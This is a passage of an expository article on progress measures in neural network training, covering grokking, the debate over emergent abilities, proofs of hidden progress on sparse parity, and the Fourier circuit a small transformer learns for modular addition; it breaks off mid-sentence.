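# Circuit-based progress measures: detecting learning inside a neural network before its behaviour changes

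## What a progress measure is and what loss curves miss

A progress measure is a number that researchers compute from a neural network during training, and that changes gradually while the network develops an ability its behaviour does not yet show. A circuit-based progress measure tracks the strength of a mechanism inside the network that researchers already understand. Researchers are interested in such measures because in some training runs the ordinary indicators hardly change for a long time and then change all at once. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reports a run in which a small network learned division in a number system with 97 elements. Within 1,000 training steps the network answered nearly all of its practice questions correctly. On questions outside the practice set it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps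 to get nearly all of those right. So for some 99,000 steps neither score showed that the network was getting closer to learning the rule. Either nothing relevant changed during those steps and the network then found the solution by chance, or something changed that the scores did not reflect.

### Training, loss and the parts of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training presents examples to the network, measures how wrong its answers are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each adjustment is a step, and a full pass through the training examples is an epoch. The measure of error is called the loss. Most of the work described here uses cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97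 possible answers has a loss of ln 97, or about 4.6, and one that is nearly certain of the correct answer has a loss near zero. A network that is confident and wrong does worse than chance, with a loss well above 4.6. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of questions on which the network gives the correct answer the highest probability.

Researchers hold back some examples from training and use them as test data. Low loss on the training data with high loss on the test data means that the network has memorised its examples without learning the rule behind them. A plateau is a stretch of training in which loss or accuracy hardly changes, and a behavioural transition is a short stretch in which performance rises sharply. Two runs with identical settings can still differ in their seed, the random starting point of the weights. During a run, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints,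 which let them take new measurements later, including of quantities nobody had thought of during the run. Most of the evidence on progress measures depends on these checkpoints.

Many networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or single symbols, and represents each one as a list of numbers. Its attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each one before it, and combines their information according to those weights. Layers of neurons then process each position separately. Finally, the network produces a score, called a logit, for every possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities.

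A circuit is a set of heads, neurons or weights in a neural network that together carry out one identifiable computation. To test whether a behaviour depends on a suspected circuit, researchers use ablation: they remove or overwrite a component and measure the remaining performance. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that ablating a component of a finished network shows only that the behaviour needs it at that checkpoint. Finding out whether the component's formation brought about the ability requires intervening in training itself.

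### Grokking as first reported

Power and colleagues used the term grokking for the pattern in which a network fits its training examples early but generalises to unseen ones only much later. They trained networks on equations of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ might be addition or division modulo 97 (arithmetic in which counting returns to 0 after 96) or the composition of permutations. Division modulo 97 has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations. The network trained on a random half of them and had to fill in the answers to the rest. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4, and the network could learn about the numbers only from the equations. The network was a transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols.

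The loss curves of this run are more misleading than the accuracy curves. Loss on the unseen equations rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall. Someone who judged the run by this loss would have concluded that it was getting worse and could reasonably have stopped it.

Power and colleagues found that this delay was typical when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalise in the time allowed. With more data, training and test performance rose more or less together. When networks learned to compose permutations of five objects from 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50 per cent. Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most of the other settings they tried. They left it out of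 the million-step run to show how late generalisation can begin. The networks never generalised on some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where they only memorised the training examples even when given 95 per cent of the table.

Later work found grokking beyond the algorithmic tasks where it first appeared. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression, statistical methods without attention heads or neurons. Late generalisation alone is therefore not evidence that a circuit is forming. Researchers have to show that a circuit is forming in the particular network.

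### Two definitions

The term "progress measure" has two founding definitions with different requirements. One comes from *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, in which Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) studied whether training on a hard search problem, sparse parity, works by blind search or by steady advance. The task in sparse parity is to tell whether a few unknown bits in a long random string contain an odd or even number of minus ones. If the advance is steady, they reasoned, there should be progress measures, which they defined as single numbers, computed from the state of training (the weights at a given step), that predict the time to success. This definition does not require the number to rise smoothly, or anyone to know what the network is computing.

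Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopted the idea and described hidden progress measures as metrics that precede the transition, are causally linked to it and change more smoothly than it does. They note that the cross-entropy loss of language models comes close, since it falls smoothly with model size while scores on many benchmarks jump, but it does not explain why the jumps happen. Their emphasis is on the mechanism, so they first found a circuit, in this case for modular addition, and then derived the measure from it. Their description does not require a measure to predict when the transition will happen.

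A count of elapsed training steps shows what the causal condition of Nanda and colleagues adds. The count rises smoothly before every transition but causes none, so the condition excludes it. Elsewhere in the same paper, they describe progress measures more loosely, as metrics that improve smoothly and precede the new behaviour, and credit that notion to Barak and colleagues. A step count meets this looser definition. It may even be a decent predictor if runs with the same settings all make the transition at about the same step, so any serious forecast has to beat it.

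A circuit's strength can also meet Nanda and colleagues' definition of a progress measure but not Barak and colleagues'. The circuit can grow smoothly, and the ability can depend on it, while its strength has no fixed relation to the time remaining before the transition, for instance because the transition also depends on some other change in the network.

Later usage is closer to the loose version. Barez and colleagues define a progress measure as a scalar computed from a model's internals that changes continuously as a mechanism forms. They add that researchers typically derive the measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. It seems best to adopt this weak definition and rely on evidence to establish whether a given measure is causal or predictive.

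### Why a performance curve can be sharp

A score can rise suddenly while the network improves gradually. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this argument about "emergent abilities", which appear to be absent from smaller language models and present in larger ones. If the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters N, say as (N/c)^α with α negative, then the probability p of getting a single token right is exp(−(N/c)^α), which also rises smoothly. If the model is then tested on five-digit answers and gets credit only when all five digits are right, its score is about p⁵, assuming the digits are roughly independent. When p is 0.5 the score is 3 per cent; at 0.7 it is 17 per cent, and at 0.9 it is 59 per cent. Plotted over several orders of magnitude of model size, this looks like an ability that switches on.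 Over the same range, the expected number of wrong digits, 5(1 − p), falls linearly in p from 2.5 to 0.5.

They tested the account on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers were scored by exact match, the ability to produce answers of four or five digits seemed to appear abruptly as model size increased. When the same outputs were scored by the number of token edits needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with size. A larger test set showed that even the small models were above chance, at a level too low for the original tests to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, more than 92 per cent of the abilities that an earlier researcher had annotated as emergent appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. Their argument concerns model size, but the same algebra applies when N is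 the number of training steps, so a gradual gain per token becomes a jump in exact-match accuracy during training.

Schaeffer and colleagues said they were not claiming that real emergence is impossible, and some of the replies report cases that look real. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters through their checkpoints. On MMLU, a set of four-option examination questions, and on three other hard benchmarks, all three models stayed at the level of guessing until their general training loss had fallen to about 2.2. The researchers also tried continuous scores on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. When they measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy, improvement still began only after the loss fell below a threshold. But another continuous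 score, the Brier score (a squared error on the probabilities), was already improving before the threshold, although Du and colleagues argue that such a decrease need not mean progress on the task. Performance also climbed gradually after the threshold, so the results show a real plateau but not a sudden jump.

Another objection is that the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for emergence across BIG-Bench can miss sudden jumps. It divides the total rise in a score by the typical rise between neighbouring models. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The total rise is 85 points and the typical step is 10, so the statistic is 8.5, which is below the cut-off, although the survey reasonably counts the last step as a discontinuity. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based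 Language Models* (2025) accepts that measurements should be continuous and internal, and still reports discontinuous behaviour. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases and not others, and they consider it an open question which transitions in behaviour reflect a real change of mechanism.

This argument does not fully explain grokking, where at least part of the sharpness must come from training itself. In the experiments of Power and colleagues, the answer is a single token, so accuracy does not depend on getting several digits right at once, and the plateau appears in the loss, which is continuous. Nanda and colleagues saw the same on modular addition, where test loss stayed high until the networks generalised after around 10,000 epochs.

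Training can be abrupt without any outside cause. This is easiest to see in a network with only two weights, u and v, which multiplies its input by uv. Let the correct multiplier be 1 and write q for uv. With inputs of unit size, the loss is ½(1 − q)², and gradient descent with very small steps changes u at the rate v(1 − q) and v at the rate u(1 − q). Each weight's rate of change is proportional to the other weight, so both change slowly while they are tiny. If they start equal, q grows at the rate 2q(1 − q). Starting from one millionth, q takes about 5.8 units of time to reach 0.1, but only 2.2 more to reach 0.9. During the first 5.8 units, the loss falls by less than a fifth, mostly near the end, while the logarithm of q rises at an almost constant rate.

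In this toy case log q is a progress measure, and one could extrapolate it to predict when the loss will drop. But this requires knowing to track q, and finding the right quantity in a real network requires studying its circuits. The toy network starts near a saddle point, where the loss is almost flat but not at a minimum. Theoretical work on deep linear networks, which Barez and colleagues review, describes learning as moving from one such region to the next, slowly near each and quickly in between. They caution that the connection between this picture and the specialisation of attention heads in realistic transformers is not yet fully established.

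A language model's loss can also decline smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly at different times. The loss is an average over many kinds of text, and each ability can affect too small a share of it to be visible. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. According to Barez and colleagues, even their formation, which accompanies a sharp improvement in the model's use of its context, appears in the overall loss only as a small bump.

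### Three claims of rising strength

What people assert on behalf of a progress measure varies a good deal, and it helps to separate three claims.

1. Detection in hindsight: once the transition has happened and the circuit is known, the measure applied to old checkpoints shows when and how the circuit was built.
2. Movement before behaviour: the measure changes appreciably during the plateau, while loss and accuracy on unseen examples do not.
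3. Forecasting: from readings taken before the transition, the measure tells whether the ability will arrive, and when, in a run whose outcome nobody yet knows.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails. A measure might accurately track the formation of a circuit but rise only when accuracy does, in which case it explains the transition and gives no warning. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) tests the second claim by applying two existing kinds of measure to checkpoints from four grokking runs to see whether either gives an advance signal. A measure that moves before behaviour still doesn't provide a forecast if researchers chose it after dissecting the finished network, because they already knew which circuit the network ended up using and at which step accuracy rose, and someone in the middle of the run knows neither. Barez and colleagues judge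 that nearly all demonstrations of internal change ahead of behavioural change are retrospective in this way.

The forecasting claim needs different evidence, namely a lead time, which is the number of steps between the warning and the event, and a comparison with simple predictors such as the step counter. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) treats hidden progress as already established and aims to turn it into scored forecasts. It criticises an earlier study of warning signals for reporting neither lead times nor a false-alarm rate. A false alarm is a warning in a run where the ability never arrives, so false alarms can be counted only if the trials include such runs. For example, the networks of Power and colleagues memorised their training examples of the cubic operation but never generalised. From training and test accuracy alone, that plateau would be hard to distinguish from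 one that is about to end.

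## Mathematical proof: steady progress in learning sparse parities

For one artificial task, sparse parity, researchers have proved that training can move steadily towards the answer while the error rate hardly changes. An input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its label is the product of k of those bits, so it is +1 when an even number of them are −1. The learner sees labelled strings and has to work out which k bits determine the label. Barak and colleagues call this the (n,k) parity problem. They chose it because a few examples contain enough information to identify the k bits, but many kinds of algorithm, including gradient descent, need a lot of computation to find them.

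### No credit for a partly correct guess

Suppose n is 50 and the relevant bits are numbers 4, 17 and 31. A learner who guesses 4, 17 and 32 has two of the three right, but the guess gives the correct label only when bits 31 and 32 have the same sign, which happens for exactly half of all strings. A guess with all three bits wrong also scores 50 per cent, because the product of one set of bits is uncorrelated with the product of any other set. So 19,599 of the 19,600 possible triples score exactly at chance, and a learner can't tell from accuracy which of them are close to the right one.

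Twenty random examples are nearly always enough to identify the right triple, because a wrong triple matches all 20 labels with a probability of about one in a million. The learner still has to search the triples to find it. When the labels contain no errors, it can avoid this search by treating each example as a linear equation modulo 2 and solving the system by Gaussian elimination, which takes roughly n examples. Gradient descent instead works from averages over examples. A method that relies on T approximate averages, each accurate to within τ, can solve the problem only when T/τ² is at least of order n^k, which is about as much work as trying every set of k bits.

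The flat loss curve is consistent with a blind search, in which training noise moves the weights around until they happen to solve the task. Such a search would have no progress measure, because a search without memory is no closer to finishing after 10,000 failures than at the start.

### The signal in the first gradient

Barak and colleagues showed that the gradient can contain information about the relevant bits even when accuracy does not. Their simplest example is a single rectified linear unit (ReLU), a neuron that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. All n weights start at 1. The loss is the correlation loss, −yŷ, where y is the label and ŷ the output. One such neuron cannot represent a parity, but its gradient is still informative.

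With an odd number of bits, the neuron is active exactly when most of them are +1. The expected gradient on weight i is minus the average of y·xᵢ, counting inactive cases as zero. Because xᵢ² = 1, multiplying y by xᵢ removes bit i from the product if the bit is relevant and adds it if it is not. The gradient therefore depends on how strongly a majority vote correlates with a product of bits, which has k − 1 bits for a relevant weight and k + 1 for an irrelevant one. Majority votes correlate more strongly with products of fewer bits.

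The case k = 2 shows why. Let a and b be the relevant bits among 51. The product y·xₐ equals x_b, and when most bits are +1, x_b is +1 about 56 per cent of the time, so the gradient on a has a definite direction. For an irrelevant bit c, the product y·x_c involves three bits and is barely correlated with the majority. By the formulas of Barak and colleagues, the ratio between the two gradients is (n − k)/(k − 1), which is 49 here, with 0.056 on a relevant weight and 0.0011 on an irrelevant one. For k = 4, the relevant gradient is only 0.0011, and the irrelevant one is about 16 times smaller.

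The correlations between a function and the products of its input bits are called Fourier coefficients, so Barak and colleagues call this difference the *Fourier gap*. A function has a Fourier gap of γ at a set S if removing any one bit from S gives a coefficient at least γ larger in size than adding any one bit does. For the majority vote, the gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). If the gradient is estimated to within γ/2, the k largest entries of the estimate are the relevant bits. The number of examples needed for this accuracy grows as n^(k−1). In the 51-bit example, reducing the sampling error on one weight to half the gap takes about 660 examples when k is 2 and about 1.7 million when k is 4.

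This is consistent with the rule that partly correct guesses do no better than chance. A guess is a single parity, so comparing it with the label tests only one set of bits. A neuron's on-off switch instead correlates slightly with many small parities at once, so the gradient tests all n bits in parallel, each of them weakly.

The argument as it stands works only for even k. A majority vote is uncorrelated with the product of any even number of bits, so for odd k both gradients vanish. Adding a constant (a bias) to the neuron's sum breaks the symmetry, and Barak and colleagues report that some of their set-ups fail for odd k without a bias.

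They also used the gap to prove that a whole two-layer ReLU network can learn sparse parity, with a width that depends on k and hardly at all on n. They start the weights at random signs in a particular symmetric arrangement, then take one training step on a batch of at least roughly n^k examples, with weight decay strong enough to erase the starting weights. This leaves the first layer as a scaled copy of the gradient, in which the relevant bits stand out. They then freeze that layer and train only the second, which is an easy problem. The result shows that gradient descent can solve sparse parity without searching, but it doesn't prove slow hidden progress, because the network finds the relevant bits in a single step. The constants are also far from practical, since even for k = 2 the full statement needs strings of well over 30,000 bits.

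### An idealised network with an exact solution

To analyse the slow progress, Barak and colleagues designed the *disjoint-PolyNet*, an architecture whose training they could solve as a differential equation. It splits the input into k equal blocks of n′ = n/k bits, takes a weighted sum within each block and multiplies the k sums together. The task is a parity with exactly one relevant bit in each block. Under the correlation loss, the expected gradient is zero on every irrelevant weight. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights.

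If every weight starts at 1 and the steps are so small that training becomes a continuous flow, all relevant weights share one value w, which obeys dw/dt = w^(k−1). For k = 3, the solution is w = 1/(1 − t), which is 2 at t = 0.5, is 10 at t = 0.9, and goes to infinity at t = 1.

The weight w determines the network's error. Each block adds w times its relevant bit to the sum of its irrelevant bits, whose weights are still 1. A block gives the wrong sign when its irrelevant bits outweigh the relevant one. If q is the probability that the irrelevant sum is smaller in magnitude than w, the network's error is ½ − ½q^k. A block of 101 bits has 100 irrelevant ones, and their sum is typically about 10 in magnitude, so the error stays near one half until w is a sizeable fraction of 10.

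| Time t | Relevant weight w | Average correlation loss, −w³ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 50.0% |
| 0.50 | 2 | −8 | 49.8% |
| 0.71 | 3.5 | −43 | 49.0% |
| 0.90 | 10 | −1,000 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | −8,000 | 6.5% |
| 0.97 | 30 | −27,000 | 0.4% |
| 0.99 | just over 100 | −1,000,000 | 0 |

These figures treat the irrelevant sum as normally distributed. The sum actually takes only even values, so the error falls in small steps and drops below 49 per cent when w passes 4, at t = 0.75. By both calculations, the network spends more than 70 per cent of its training time getting from 50 to 49 per cent error.

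Barak and colleagues prove a general version. For k of at least 3, the fraction of the time to zero error that passes before the error reaches 49 per cent is 1 minus a term of order n′^(1−k/2). For k = 3, this term shrinks as one over the square root of the block size, so it should be ten times smaller when blocks are a hundred times longer. With 10,001 bits per block, the error reaches 49 per cent at w near 35, or t near 0.97, which leaves about 3 per cent of the time, compared with about 28 per cent for 101 bits. For k = 4, the plateau takes up about 96 per cent of the time even with 101 bits per block.

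Barak and colleagues call this a loss plateau, but strictly it is a plateau in the error. The expected correlation loss falls from the start, as the table shows, and could itself serve as the progress measure. The fall would be hard to see in a real run, though, because the loss on a single example initially varies by about 1,000 around an average of −1. It takes roughly a million examples to tell that average from zero.

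In this idealised case, a progress measure can also be used to predict when the transition will happen. For k = 3, the time left until w blows up is exactly 1/w, so measuring the relevant weight once, at any moment, is enough to calculate the time of the transition. An observer would not need to know the relevant bits in advance, because in expectation only their weights change.

However, the forecast depends on the initial signs of the weights. If these are random, the product of the relevant weights is negative in half of all runs. For k = 3, the relevant weights in those runs shrink in size as 1/(1 + t), and the network never learns. At t = 0.1, the relevant weights have moved by 0.11 in a run that will succeed and by 0.09 in one that will not. The two runs would be hard to tell apart from the distance moved alone, and using it to predict learning would give a false alarm in the second.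 Also recording whether the weights are growing or shrinking would separate the runs immediately.

Real training takes finite, noisy steps, so Barak and colleagues also prove that a disjoint-PolyNet learns from batches of any size, down to a single example, provided its relevant weights start with a positive product. They choose a learning rate so small that the accumulated noise never moves a weight by more than one half, while the drift on the relevant weights accumulates in one direction. Because the learning rate is so small, their bound on the number of steps is of order n′^(2k−1). For 30 bits and k = 3, this is over 17 million steps, even before the logarithmic factors. In the experiments, ordinary PolyNets, which lack the separate blocks, learned parities of that size in under 100,000 steps. The proof therefore shows that the drift eventually outweighs the noise, but gives little indication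 of how soon.

### How far the proof extends

Later work has removed some of these restrictions, mostly one at a time. *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) proves that, for two relevant bits, ordinary small-batch training works when both layers of a ReLU network learn together, and that the number of examples needed grows only slightly faster than n. The proof divides training into two phases. In the first, the weights are small and training moves many of the neurons towards the relevant bits independently. In the second, the network maintains and balances the features it has learned. Only a small fraction of the neurons need to become aligned with the relevant bits in the first phase, because the growth of the second layer amplifies those that do. This is much closer to the picture of a mechanism that builds up before performance improves, and it holds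 for a standard network, though only for k = 2, the easiest non-trivial case.

For larger k, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that two-layer networks learn from about n^(k−1) examples when trained with a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. This is in line with the lower bound for methods that work from averages. But the batches are still huge: according to an appendix to *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), the method takes only about log n steps, each on a batch of order n^(k−1) examples. With so few steps, there is hardly a plateau during which a progress measure could detect learning.

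The starting weights matter a great deal. Barak and colleagues could prove a gap only for weights that start as random signs, because their proof relies on exact formulas for the Fourier coefficients of a majority vote. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that with Gaussian starting weights, which make the votes unequal, the coefficients of the vote are on average exponentially small in the number of relevant bits. They also analyzed a one-hidden-layer ReLU network trained by gradient descent with a little Gaussian noise. Unless the number of steps or neurons is exponentially large, the weights change almost entirely at random and the network learns nothing useful, so a progress measure would not detect any learning.

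That result concerns parities of very many bits. With 100 neurons, strings of 10,000 bits, unit noise and 100,000 steps, its conditions hold only when at least about 1,900 bits are relevant. For a handful of relevant bits, the bound on the coefficients is larger than 1 and so rules nothing out. Barak and colleagues computed the gaps for Gaussian and uniform starting weights by brute force, over all 32,768 strings of 15 bits, and found that a fair share of the random starts had gaps comparable to that of an unweighted majority. At the other extreme, *Learning High-Degree Parities (2024)* considers parities of nearly all n bits. A two-layer ReLU network that starts from random signs learns them perfectly, but with a Gaussian start and gradients of limited precision, training on the correlation loss provably fails. Because the task and the architecture are the same in both cases, they do not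 by themselves determine whether steady progress occurs.

Two papers from the autumn of 2026 take the theory in other directions. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) starts from the Fourier gap and examines how to learn with less precise gradients. It replaces neurons connected to every bit with neurons that are each connected to a small pool of bits. A relevant bit shows up in the gradient whenever some pool contains all the other relevant bits. Small pools seldom do, so the network needs many of them, and this extra width lets it tolerate less precision. Here too, a single round of gradients is enough, and it can identify every parity of k bits.

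*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) is more directly relevant to interpreting progress measures. It studies a tree-shaped network of small tensors learning the parity of all n bits, and proves that no spurious minimum-norm minima block the way to the solution. It also examines a state where the network has "halfway" learned the target. A descending path leads from this state, but its order is at least n/2, which roughly means that the loss around the state is almost perfectly flat when n is large. A network can therefore have half of the solution and still need a very long time to learn the rest.

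### What the experiments found

Barak and colleagues trained about 100 million models, most of them small. Their main test covered 15 architectures: two-layer networks of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons with ReLU or polynomial responses, single neurons with zigzag or wave-like responses, and PolyNets. For strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits and k of 2, 3 and 4, they combined every architecture with batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three kinds of random start and three loss functions. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 attempts reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps for at least one of four learning rates. This standard is lenient, since most attempts could fail and the best learning rate could be chosen afterwards. Still, the tests covered a much wider range of settings than the proofs do, including Gaussian and uniform starts. Transformers were less dependable and needed batches of at least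 16 and a more elaborate optimiser, Adam.

Several of the results are hard to reconcile with blind search. On small problems, training time grew as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k, even though the networks have no built-in information that only a few of the n bits matter. On longer strings, training time grew faster than this power, which would not happen if training were just a search through sets of k bits.

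The distribution of training times is stronger evidence that, at least for these tasks, the arrival of the ability is not a rare random event that is equally likely at every step. A search that tried one random triple per step among 30 bits would have 4,060 to choose from, and about 1 per cent of runs would find the right one within 40 steps, or some 10,000 runs in a million. Barak and colleagues plotted the training times of a million trials and found none near the start, though a fair number of runs took far longer than usual.

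Much of the variation came from the starting weights. When Barak and colleagues repeated a run from the same starting weights with different random examples, the loss curves and finishing times were similar, but they varied widely across different starting weights. They also varied the width from 1 to 3 million neurons on problems of 30, 40 and 50 bits with k = 3, with 1,000 runs for each setting. They found no sign that training sped up in proportion to width, which would be expected if each neuron were searching separately. Extra neurons mainly reduced the number of very slow runs.

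They also flipped labels at random, which makes Gaussian elimination fail. With 49 per cent of the labels wrong, every expected gradient shrinks to a fiftieth of its noiseless value, yet a network of 100 ReLU neurons still learned which of the 50 input bits were relevant.

Some networks learn without a plateau. In networks of 100 or 1,000 neurons with polynomial activations, the error began to fall early and declined roughly linearly, faster with larger widths and batches. ReLU networks still had plateaus at every batch size. So whether progress is hidden depends on the architecture as well as the task. Barak and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

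### The weight-movement measure

Barak and colleagues propose measuring progress by the largest change in any weight since the start of training, ρ = max |w_t − w_0|, taken over a neuron's weights or over the whole first layer. The Fourier gap motivates this measure. If the gradient stays close to its initial value, each weight follows a random walk with a slight constant drift, which is strongest on the relevant bits. After t steps, a drift of β per step has moved a weight by βt, while noise of size σ per step has moved it by about σ√t, so the drift has the larger effect once t exceeds (σ/β)².

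In the earlier example of one ReLU neuron and 51 bits, with batches of 32, this takes about 5 steps for k = 2 and about 12,000 for k = 4. It takes several times longer for the relevant weight to stand out from the largest of 51 random walks. So the measure also has an early period in which noise hides the signal, and this period lengthens quickly with k.

Barak and colleagues plotted ρ next to the loss and accuracy of the same runs. The measure rose while both were flat, and it rose differently in networks trained on pure noise. Plots of individual weights in a neuron with a wave-like response show why the loss lags behind. The loss began to fall only when the relevant weights had outgrown all the irrelevant ones. In separate measurements of a similar neuron, the Fourier gap grew during training. The theory does not explain this growth because it treats the gradient as fixed.

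Barak and colleagues use ρ to refute the idea that training is a search without memory, which only requires ρ to differ between a learning run and a run on noise. They did not try to characterise how ρ grows, which a forecast would require.

ρ is also not a circuit-based measure in the sense that matters for larger networks. Barak and colleagues derived it from a theorem about gradients, without having to analyse the inside of a trained network. It can therefore be computed without knowing the relevant bits, but it does not separate learning the rule from other changes in the weights. They observed grokking when they trained a network repeatedly on a small fixed sample with some weight decay. Such a network must change its weights to memorise the sample before it generalises, so ρ can rise for reasons unrelated to the rule. In parity networks that split into competing subnetworks, ρ also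 cannot show which subnetwork is growing.

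## Modular addition: the algorithm found in the trained network

Nanda and colleagues traced the circuit that a small transformer had learned for addition modulo 113, from the input symbols to the output scores. They found that the network turns each number into a position on a circle, adds numbers by rotating around the circle, and scores each possible answer by how close it lies to the final position.

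### The network and its training

The network receives three tokens (a, b and an equals sign) and gives its answer at the equals sign. The embedding, a lookup table, turns each token into 128 numbers. These pass through one layer, which has four attention heads followed by 512 ReLU neurons. The output weights turn the neurons' activity into a logit for each of the 113 possible answers.

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. They used AdamW, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size to each weight, with a learning rate of 0.001 and weight decay of 1. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, each a single step on the whole training set. The final loss was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which means that the network typically assigned all but about one four-millionth of the probability to the right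 answer.

### Addition on a circle

Addition modulo 113 can be pictured as movement around a clock face with the numbers 0 to 112 spaced evenly around it. Adding b to a means starting at a and moving b places forward, with 0 following 112. Consecutive numbers can also be placed further apart. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle k times. Frequencies k and 113 − k give the same arrangement in opposite directions, which leaves 56 distinct frequencies.

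For each of a few frequencies, the network does the following:

1. The embedding converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), the coordinates of the two numbers on the circle.
2. The attention heads and neurons combine these into the coordinates of the sum, using two trigonometric identities: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
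3. For every possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), and add up the results for the different frequencies.

When describing the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues misprint the first term of the cosine identity as cos(wa)cos(wa), but they give the identity correctly later.

If a is 60 and b is 70, the sum is 130, so the right answer modulo 113 is 17. For c = 17, the angle w(a+b−c) is w × 113, a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1 at every frequency. For any other c, the cosine is below 1 at every frequency.

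The embedding is a lookup table and the output weights only form weighted sums, so both are simple. The difficult part is multiplying a wave in a by a wave in b. Attention can do this because a head multiplies the information it moves by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input. In this network, the weight that a head gives to a is about 0.5 + α(cos wa − cos wb) + β(sin wa − sin wb), where α and β are constants for each head. Two heads, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52, each use such weights to move waves of the head's own frequency, which produces the required products.

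The other two heads both have attention weights at frequency 42, but with opposite signs. When one gives weight p to a, the other gives it 1 − p. Because they move nearly the same information, their combined output is nearly the same whatever p is. They amplify the embedding, which Nanda and colleagues speculate the network needs because weight decay keeps the embedding small. They contribute no products, so the products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must come from the neurons.

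A neuron that squared its input could produce these products easily, since (cos wa + cos wb)² contains the term 2cos(wa)cos(wb). A ReLU does something similar. It outputs half the sum of its input and the input's absolute value, which, like the square, is the same for x and −x. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, using a simpler network without attention that had learned addition modulo 23. When they replaced its ReLUs after training with absolute values or squares, it still answered every question correctly. With x or x³, which lack this symmetry, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, no better than guessing.

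### Why one frequency is not enough

An answer that is off by x gets a score of cos(wx), multiplied by the amplitude the network gives that frequency. If the network used only one frequency, with an amplitude of 1, the right answer would score 1 and the highest-scoring wrong answers would score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, a difference of only 0.0015. The difference is the same for every frequency because 113 is prime, so each frequency puts the numbers on the same 113 points of a circle, in a different order. The frequency only determines which wrong answers come close. For frequency 14, they are the ones off by 8, because 14 × 8 = 112, one step short of a full turn.

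To make the right answer about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up, the network needs a lead of 10 between their logits. With one frequency, this would take an amplitude of about 6,500, and weight decay penalises the large weights that such an amplitude requires. Several frequencies together are much cheaper, as the scores for the five that this network uses show, with an amplitude of 1 for each:

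| Error in the answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

An answer off by 8 nearly ties with the right one at frequency 14 but scores close to −1 at frequency 35. An answer off by 16 scores close to 1 at both, but −0.65 at frequency 52 (Nanda and colleagues incorrectly print −0.56). Answers off by 16 still come closest to the right one, with a total score 2.41 lower. An amplitude of a little over 4 at each frequency therefore gives the right answer a lead of 10.

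Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, tested how many frequencies a network without attention needs by keeping one, two or three and removing the rest. The network could not do the task with one frequency. Its loss was still considerable with two and close to zero with three.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved a general version. Suppose a network uses m frequencies drawn at random, all with an amplitude of 1, to add modulo n. With probability at least ρ, the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

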